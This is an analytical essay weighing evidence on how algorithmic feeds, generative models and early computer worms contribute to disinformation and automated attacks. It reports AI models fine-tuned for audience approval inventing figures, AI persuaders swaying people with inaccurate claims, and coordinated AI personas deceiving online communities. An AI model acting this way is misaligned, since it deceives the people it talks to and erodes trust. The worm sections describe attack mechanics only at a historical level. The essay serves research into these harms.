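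Many people at the time blamed bots, which are accounts run by software. To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues removed every account that a detection program identified as a bot, and the gap between false and true stories remained. It also remained when they removed all the cascades started by bots, and when they used a second detection program. Bots sped up the spread of true and false stories by about the same amount. The gap therefore came from people, who were more willing to retweet falsehoods.

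Removing the bots tests the role of automation, though, and only indirectly the role of AI. A bot can be a simple script, and taking it out of the data does not take out the software that decided what people saw. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, date the introduction of Twitter's feed algorithm to 2016. For most of the period in the data, then, users saw a plain chronological timeline, and stories could spread mainly through people sharing them. This timing is good evidence for the weak claim, but it isn't conclusive, because Vosoughi and colleagues pooled all the years and the number of false stories reached one of its peaks at the end of 2016, when the algorithm may have been helping to spread them.

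It is less clear why people prefer to pass on falsehoods. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the rumours that about 5,000 users retweeted with the tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days. The false rumours were more novel than the true ones, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers do not claim that novelty causes retweets. But if it does, fabricated stories have a lasting advantage, because the people who invent them can make them as surprising as they like.

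Fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, and their choices could have distorted the comparison. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. In a note, they discuss an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours got more shares on average than false ones. They consider it less definitive because it was smaller and ended before false news increased after 2013. The Facebook study still leaves some doubt about whether the Twitter result holds elsewhere.

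Vosoughi and colleagues also make no claim about intent. Their false stories include honest mistakes as well as deliberate lies, so they measured the spread of misinformation, of which disinformation is only a part. *The cultural ecology of social media* cites research in which flagged misinformation makes up a tiny minority of what is online. If so, the extra retweets spread only a small amount of content more widely.

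A platform's rewards can also encourage careless sharing. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that likes and comments train people to share. People who have often received attention for sharing news begin to share it on cue, without considering whether it is true. On this account, users themselves carry out an optimisation process without needing a learned program. They post, count the reactions and repeat what drew them.

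Ceylan and colleagues showed Facebook users 16 headlines, each with a simulated share button, and asked how automatic their news sharing usually was. In the first study, of 200 participants, people with strong sharing habits shared 43% of the true headlines and 38% of the false ones, compared with 15% and 6% for people with weak habits. The 15% of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 37% of the false headlines shared. In a later study of 836 participants, people with strong habits also shared more headlines that went against their own politics (16%, compared with 3% for people with weak habits).

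There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Transparent Replications, a project that re-checks published research, found in its 2025 *Report #12* that most of the percentages in the second study are predictions from a statistical model, not direct descriptions of the data. Nobody could belong to that study's "weak habit" group, because membership would require a score below the lowest that the questionnaire allowed. One of the four questions about sharing mistakenly asked about reading. The reviewers found many of the same faults in the first and third studies, though Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious the faults are. The first study's figures are inconsistent in any case, because the paper gives an overall sharing rate of 5% for false headlines, which is lower than the rate it gives for either the weak or the strong group.

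There is stronger evidence for the simpler finding that some people share a lot of both true and false items. Ceylan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of false items a person shared correlated strongly with the number of true ones, at 0.73 in one sample and 0.68 in another. But heavy sharers may not be the main reason false stories spread further than true ones. On Twitter, the accounts that spread false stories were slightly less active and had fewer followers than those that spread true ones.

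### Selection by counting

Readers can only share what they see, so the spread of disinformation depends partly on how feeds select posts. If ranking posts by a simple count of likes or reposts is enough to make a feed worse, then harmful selection doesn't require AI either. Platforms seldom let outsiders test different ranking rules on their users, so much of the evidence comes from simulations.

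In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built an artificial platform with 500 users. A language model played every user, using a profile based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Larooij and Törnberg then examined who followed whom and whose posts spread.

The E–I index measures political separation by comparing links between opposing camps (external) with links inside a camp (internal). It is 0 when the two are equally common and −1 when all links are internal. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means that about 92% of the links joined users of the same camp. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, with a tenth of the posts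 receiving 90% of the reposts. Users with more extreme politics attracted slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". Their description of the platform contradicts this. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts the user followed and five drawn from high-engagement posts by other accounts. Engagement ranking therefore produced half of the timeline, although it was a simple kind that counted reposts and did not involve machine learning.

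In one experiment, Larooij and Törnberg chose the five outside posts by recency instead of by reposts. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, and the most popular user's average follower count fell from 203 to 56. Counting reposts had evidently caused much of the inequality, because posts that were already popular were shown to more people and became more popular still. However, the separation into political camps did not shrink, and the link between extreme politics and popularity became stronger. The claim that these problems arise without ranking is therefore better supported for these two than for inequality.

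Larooij and Törnberg did not measure whether posts were true. Their simulation is also awkward evidence that a social problem doesn't depend on AI, because although the ranking rule used no AI, every user was a language model. The conclusion holds for people only if people would have followed and reposted in the same way. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models, which makes it less likely that the patterns come from a peculiarity of one model but doesn't show that the models behave like people.

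*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of disinformation, using simulated users that follow programmed rules. Each message has a quality between −1 and +1, which stands for how informative it is. Users reshare a message only if its quality exceeds a personal threshold and it is striking enough to prompt them. A feed holds ten messages. One rule puts the newest message first, and the other simply counts reshares and puts the most reshared message first.

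They tried both rules on four kinds of platform, each with about 10,000 users. Messages go to communities on the Reddit-like platform and to the sender's followers on the Twitter-like one. The Facebook-like platform combines friends, groups and pages, and on the TikTok-like one every message can reach everyone. The table gives the average quality of the messages users saw.

| Simulated platform | Newest first | Most reshared first |
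|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Ranking messages by reshare count, which requires no AI, removed nearly all the quality on the TikTok-like platform, even though it did not favour bad messages. The first few messages collected reshares before others had been written, so they stayed at the top of every feed and kept later ones out. Only 0.2% of messages were ever seen, roughly ten per run and about as many as one feed can hold, compared with 16.9% when feeds showed the newest first. The quality of those few messages was a matter of chance, and the average for a run varied from −0.243 to +0.439.

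A real service would not show the same ten videos forever, since its ranking also depends on how recent a post is and who is watching. The result still shows that selection can fail without any preference for falsehood, because a false story can spread as a result of appearing early enough.

The slight improvement on the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms depends on an assumption about what people share. Saeed and colleagues explain that the simulated users reshared only messages above a certain quality, so a high reshare count was a sign of quality. The real Twitter users in Vosoughi and colleagues' data preferred to retweet falsehoods. If the simulated users had shared that preference, the same counting rule would probably have lowered quality.

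The Reddit-like result is weaker than the table suggests. That platform had only 2,000 links between 10,000 users and 100 communities, so most users must have belonged to none. Under either rule, only about 0.8% of messages reached anyone. With so few messages seen, the order of the feed could hardly matter. Saeed and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect to the way communities confine messages, but a more densely connected version would be a better test.

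Other fixed rules can also affect opinions. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, again used language models as users and scored their opinions from −1 to +1. One of their rules recommended people who had many connections in common, and another also considered how similar their opinions were. Both are formulas that involve no learning. Compared with no recommendations, they generally increased average polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, with differences of up to 0.12 in the main experiments. That is a noticeable change, since the variance cannot exceed 1 on this scale. But the experiment did not measure falsehood, and an opinion can be extreme without resting on anything false.

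### Switching real feeds on and off

Experiments on real platforms avoid the problem of artificial users, but they involve the platforms' ranking software, most of which uses machine learning. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe Twitter's ranking in April 2023 as based on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Such a system is AI under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act.

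In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from. The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

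Users did not particularly want this. They rated the algorithm's selection very slightly higher overall, but its political tweets lower than those in the chronological set. Yet Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own tests, in which the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. At least for politics, the algorithm's proxy for what users wanted did not match the preferences they reported.

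The largest experiments on changing a feed took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both. In Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the main comparison, users who received a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. Milli and colleagues note that comparing two groups of users will miss any effect of ranking on what people write, because that effect would reach everyone on the platform, including users with a chronological feed.

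Gauthier and colleagues suspected another reason for the null result. An algorithm might change people when they first encounter it, and the change might persist after they stop using it. In the summer of 2023 they ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

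Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who changed to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study.

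The accounts people followed may explain this. Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect past ranking, so it is a poor guide to what would happen without an algorithm.

The contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is less certain than either result alone. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a feed for the experiment, but participants had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often college-educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the contrast remained, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire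 for control, could explain part of it.

These experiments cannot show what AI does to public debate, although they are often taken as evidence of it. Moving from an algorithmic to a chronological feed removes the learned ranking and the engagement objective at the same time. On X it also changes which posts are eligible, since the algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. It is therefore unclear from these comparisons whether a feed that ranked the same posts by a simple count of likes would have produced much the same anger or very little of it.

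The experiments also do not measure disinformation. Whether a tweet is angry or partisan does not show whether it is accurate, and people may change their minds because they have learned something true. The X experiment's closest measure of reliability is how often different sources appeared. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. That takes readers away from people whose job includes checking facts, but Gauthier and colleagues did not check whether the posts were true.

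Studies that examined the reliability of sources disagree about whether algorithmic feeds are worse than chronological ones. Larooij and Törnberg cite work by Bandy and Diakopoulos in which Twitter's chronological feed carried less low-quality news than its algorithmic one. Saeed and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found that the algorithmic feed surfaced more reliable content. In the Meta experiment, people who moved to the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The evidence that learned engagement ranking promotes divisive posts is fairly strong, at least for Twitter in 2023, but it is unsettled whether such ranking promotes false posts more than a chronological feed does.

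Even when false stories reach more people, they may persuade few of them. *The cultural ecology of social media* disputes the common assumption that exposure leads directly to belief, and cites research in which people rarely change their minds in response to propaganda. The X experiment is evidence against the strongest version of that view, since seven weeks of a different feed changed some opinions. But the changes were modest, and the results suggest they occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to conservative messages.

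### Changing what the feed rewards

If the objective is a large part of the problem, a different objective should help even if the feed is still ranked. Larooij and Törnberg tested this on their artificial platform with a "bridging" feed, which favoured posts that scored highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. The share of links within a camp fell from about 92% to 87% (the E–I index moved from −0.84 to −0.74). The connection between extreme politics and popularity also weakened substantially, which none of their other five changes achieved. Inequality rose slightly, because a few high-scoring posts attracted much of the attention.

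The scores for empathy and reasoning came from Perspective, a Google service that rates text with machine-learning models. The bridging feed therefore used more AI than the repost count it replaced, and its results were mostly better. This was only a simulation, but it is some evidence against the view that less AI means less harm.

Milli and colleagues tested another objective with real tweets. From the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated in a survey, they picked the ten that the user most wanted to see, which requires no AI. The resulting timeline contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides than Twitter's own selection. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may give them a more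 pleasant feed that also shuts out opposing views.

That result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Engagement ranking had supplied about half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility, they greatly reduced the hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment in which other researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down X's algorithmic feed. This targeted change affected how users felt about the opposing party, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off did not.

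All these objectives concern tone and preference. To act on disinformation directly, a platform would have to reward truth. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* describes six experiments (951 participants in total) in which social rewards and punishments, such as likes and dislikes, depended on whether the information was true. Participants then shared considerably more true information relative to false, and their engagement did not fall. In their fourth study, Ceylan and colleagues rewarded some participants for accuracy over 80 training trials, and report that people can form sharing habits that respond to whether a story is true. Transparent Replications found fewer faults in that study than in the other three.

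The rewards in these experiments changed what people shared without any change to a ranking algorithm, which further supports the view that incentives matter in their own right. But the experimenters already knew which items were true, whereas a platform has to find out. Human fact-checkers are slow compared with the spread of a popular falsehood. On Twitter, the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. Checking every post before it spreads would probably require software that has learned to judge claims, so a feed that rewarded truth might need more AI than one that rewards clicks.

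## What do generative models add to disinformation?

Before generative models, a large disinformation campaign needed a large staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 who published almost 1,000 items a week at their height, across 470 pages, accounts and groups. The campaign reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, though researchers still disagree about its effect. If the staff and output figures describe the same team, each person produced only two or three items a week, so much of the work must have been something other than writing, such as running the false accounts.

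A generative model could make such an operation cheaper, increase its output or let it work in more languages. It could also tailor messages to individuals, write more persuasively or hold conversations with readers. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and the best field evidence on the first three comes from a single website.

### Cost, volume and languages

In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University, revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the site because its operators had changed their method. Until 20 September 2023 they copied articles word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. From then on, they used a language model to rewrite articles from Fox News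 and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the wording stopped matching anything else online, and because one early article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

Wack and colleagues compared the 22,889 articles the site posted before and after the change, between April and November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier earlier months as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase.

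A before-and-after comparison of one site can't separate the model's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge. It is also unclear how much labour the model saved, since copying an article takes almost no effort. The model clearly added a political slant that the original articles lacked, and wording that a search couldn't trace to another outlet. Some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions, such as to favour Republicans or be cynical about NATO. The operators could therefore draw on mainstream outlets, whereas before they had needed sources that already shared their slant. The model also scored articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which ones to use.

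Wack and colleagues conclude that the site's range of topics widened. They used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has only one topic and grows as the article divides more evenly among several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this shows that the typical article mixed more topics, which is different from the site covering more of them. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth.

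The site did not necessarily spread 2.4 times as much disinformation, because most of its articles probably served to make it look like a real newspaper. Among them the operators planted more than a dozen carefully crafted, entirely fictional stories. One claimed that the Ukrainian president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The study does not show that the model made these stories more numerous or more successful.

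Nobody outside the operation knows what it cost. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes an investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, as saying that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. This impression is informed, but no measurement supports it.

There is even less evidence on languages. DC Weekly used a model to translate Russian state media into English, but translation software could already do this roughly. Fluency may not be the main obstacle. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, argues that a convincing false persona also needs the right name, clothing, regional references and political memories. It predicts that effective operations will keep depending on local networks, and therefore that campaigns combining people and AI are more likely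 than fully autonomous ones.

### Persuasive articles and conversations

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3 and found that the model could write highly persuasive propaganda. Wack and colleagues ran a similar test with DC Weekly's own articles, surveying 880 American adults about ten articles from each period on the invasion of Ukraine. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The model therefore let the operators publish more without an evident loss of persuasiveness, but it did not make the articles more convincing. That result applies to a model that is now several generations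 old.

AI has a much clearer advantage in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinions than the control conversation did.

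| Persuader | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They had chosen the proposals themselves, had been paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

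The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the models averaged 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

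These experiments concerned policy arguments, not invented stories, but they still matter for disinformation because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' beliefs about whether a persuader had made things up were also almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The comparison with people may exaggerate what AI would add to an organised campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A troll farm could write long answers in advance and paste them in. If AI's advantage is mostly speed and quantity, prepared text might provide some of it, but the experiments did not test this.

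Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by asking people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

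Less evidence supports the idea that models persuade by tailoring messages to each person's traits. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) reviews research on political messages matched to people's personalities and finds mixed results, with effects that are small at best and depend on context. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the difference between AI and human persuaders largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for the number of claims, which leaves little for tailoring to explain. Conversation allows a simpler kind of tailoring, in which the persuader answers the other person's objections, but human persuaders can do that too.

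### Coordinated personas

A generative model can hold thousands of conversations, each under a different name. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms", groups of AI agents that coordinate, join online communities and create the impression that many people agree. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* contrasts these with older networks of automated accounts, which only repeat slogans or repost propaganda. A swarm could respond to criticism, change a story that wasn't working and build trust over time.

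Changing a story according to how people react is optimisation, and the website owners in Veles did it by watching their traffic. A swarm could do it inside each conversation, without staff. However, Schroeder and colleagues describe a threat and do not measure how well a swarm would work on real people.

The documented operations are more modest. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a campaign that OpenAI named "Sneer review". Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article claiming that the game had provoked a widespread backlash. A few people could have done all this by hand, though more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports of political campaigns and covert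 operations using AI to converse with members of the public. The effect of such conversations outside experiments remains largely unknown.

Not all political use of AI is deceptive, either. An interview study of Taiwan and India, also titled *Generative Propaganda*, found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor its main effect. The Indian creators wanted to persuade people and often made their use of AI obvious, which reduced their legal and reputational risks. Counting all AI-generated propaganda as disinformation would therefore give too high a figure.

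### Training a model to win an audience

Someone who only wants likes or sales may also end up with a model that makes things up, much as fine-tuning on clicks produced clickbait. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, their name for competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty or safety. They used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters.

The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all the characters based on short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

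El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the losing version and makes the version that most of the audience preferred more probable. The other, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two versions. For a single source, it minimises

−log π(m | a) − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂).

Here a is the source, m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, m is the winner, tᵢ is the opinion of character i, and π is the probability that the model assigns to a text. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither term penalises falsehood.

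Both methods made the models more popular with the simulated audience. In the social media task, posts that Qwen wrote after training with text feedback won 57.5% of contests against posts from the untrained model. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the texts for harm with five questions, which they call probes. The table shows the percentage of texts that each probe flagged.

| Probe | Qwen: untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama: untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
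|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

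The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test of 1,024. Llama's rate fell under both training methods, but it started higher than Qwen's rate after training. On this measure, the choice of model therefore mattered more than the training.

The abstract also pairs figures from two different models when it says that a 4.9% gain in votes "coincides with" 22.3% more disinformation. The gain in votes is from Llama, and the rise in disinformation is from Qwen.

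"Disinformation" also overstates what the probe detects. The probe checks only whether a text contains numbers or other quantitative claims that are missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post gave the figure as 80. The probe would miss an invented quotation, and it would flag a correct figure that the model added from outside the source. It also does not test for intent to deceive.

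El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose by 77% under text feedback but fell by 12% under rejection fine-tuning, and Llama's again fell under both. In the election task, disinformation did not change on average. The untrained Qwen scored 2.70% in this round and 1.66% in the first, although neither audience had influenced it, so chance can apparently shift these small percentages by a point. The increases in populism and in misleading sales pitches are more reliable, since they appeared for both models with both audiences.

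The only test with human judges was about sales, and they preferred the trained Llama's product description in 56.2% of 925 choices. It is unknown whether real readers would prefer posts with invented figures. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and could penalise fabrication.

*Moloch's Bargain* compares the same model before and after it was trained to please an audience, so any increase in harm comes from the pressure to please. It doesn't compare the model with human copywriters competing for the same audience, or with a program that follows fixed rules. A person paid for each like might invent more numbers than Qwen did, or fewer. The experiment is therefore evidence that optimisation can make a model less honest, but it can't show that AI makes pursuing an audience more harmful.

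### Supply, demand and distribution

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown because, although AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, production costs hardly limited how much of it people consumed. Misinformation was already cheap to make and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of it and tends to seek it out. More supply would increase consumption only if these people couldn't already find enough. Everyone's attention is also limited, so the main difficulty is reaching people.

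They make a similar case about quality. Photo-editing software has long allowed convincing forgeries, but a real picture taken out of context is often good enough for people who want to believe the story. Generative AI could also improve reliable news. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation, because people see so much more reliable content.

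In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the argument after the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more. They also stress that mass persuasion is hard by any method. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

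Evidence from actual operations mostly supports the point about distribution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda* reports on an early OpenAI review of five operations that used the company's models. None of the operations reached many people. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes Operation Overload, a campaign that emails its own fakes to hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate. Its operators evidently have more content than audience, and even a debunking gives them publicity.

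The argument is weaker on how supply affects what people see. Even if people spend no more time on disinformation, a larger supply gives feeds and readers more to choose from, so the winning items may become more extreme. In the earlier headline example, drafting 2.4 times as many headlines (24 instead of 10) would raise the winner's expected provocation from 1.09 to 1.38.

Conversation is a more serious difficulty. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people and then misinform them, but dismissed this as "entirely speculative". In their 2025 essay, Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions considerably. They suggest that the models persuade mainly by providing facts, which would give truth an advantage, and cite a study in which a model weakened belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies.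 Later results from Hackenburg and colleagues count against such an advantage, because inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

Getting people into such conversations remains difficult. Simon and Altay cite research by Chen and colleagues finding that ordinary campaign methods are currently much easier to scale up than persuasion by language models, because of the cost of reaching people. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that a 14-minute exchange would be easy to reproduce elsewhere. They add that how often people see a message varies much more than how persuasive messages are.

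One way around this obstacle is to reach people through chatbots they already use. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. A propagandist who gets a claim into a chatbot's answers doesn't have to get it into anyone's feed, and the answer goes to someone who asked for it. The audit doesn't show how often ordinary users ask about such claims. Simon and Altay report that only 7% of people in an eight-country survey used generative AI for news and information about politics, though that survey dates from 2024.

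The argument also rests mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, and Simon, Altay and Mercier say they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere. Where few reliable outlets cover a subject, invented stories face less competition, and cheaper production could matter more.

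## Do automated attacks on computers need AI?

A false story spreads only if people read it and pass it on, but an attack on computers with an unrepaired flaw can spread through software alone. Some of the most disruptive attacks on record used neither AI nor optimisation, which is evidence against the view that optimisation is the source of every such hazard.

### Worms that followed fixed rules

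A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from machine to machine. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that disrupted the early Internet for days. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, explains that the worm exploited flaws in two standard programs, tried dictionary words as passwords and looked for machines that trusted the one it was already on. Some sites reported that the word lists broke more than half of their passwords. *The Morris Worm*, an FBI retrospective, estimates that the worm hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers within 24 hours, though the figure of 6,000 seems to have begun as a guess.

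The damage came from a bad rule. Morris feared that administrators would fool the worm into treating their machines as already infected, so he made it copy itself about one time in seven even when a machine appeared to be infected. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else. The worm had no score to raise, so a badly chosen objective was not the cause. Its password guessing resembles optimisation, since it tried options and kept the ones that worked, but a wrong guess gave no hint about which guess would be closer.

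SQL Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was simpler still. The whole program was 376 bytes, and it sent copies of itself to random Internet addresses. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, and that the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines.

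Random guessing is enough to explain this speed. Each early copy sent about 4,000 probes a second, and there were about 4.3 billion possible addresses. If 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, a copy would find one about every 14 seconds. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K the rate at which each copy finds victims while almost all are still uninfected. Then

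growth in i per second = K × i × (1 − i).

While i is tiny, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/K, or about 10 seconds. The result would match the published 8.5 seconds if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable, and Moore and colleagues regard 75,000 as a minimum. Their figures aren't entirely consistent, because they also estimate that each copy infected seven machines a minute, which would mean a doubling time of 6 seconds. On any of these estimates, no administrator could have reacted in time.

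The ten-minute figure is also plausible. After about three minutes, the worm was sending 55 million probes a second across the Internet. At that rate, another three minutes of random probing would reach 90% of all addresses. That leaves about four minutes to allow for congested networks and for the mistakes that Moore and colleagues found in the worm's random number generator.

Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, leading to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Many sites began to block it within an hour, but by then it had long since infected nearly every computer it could.

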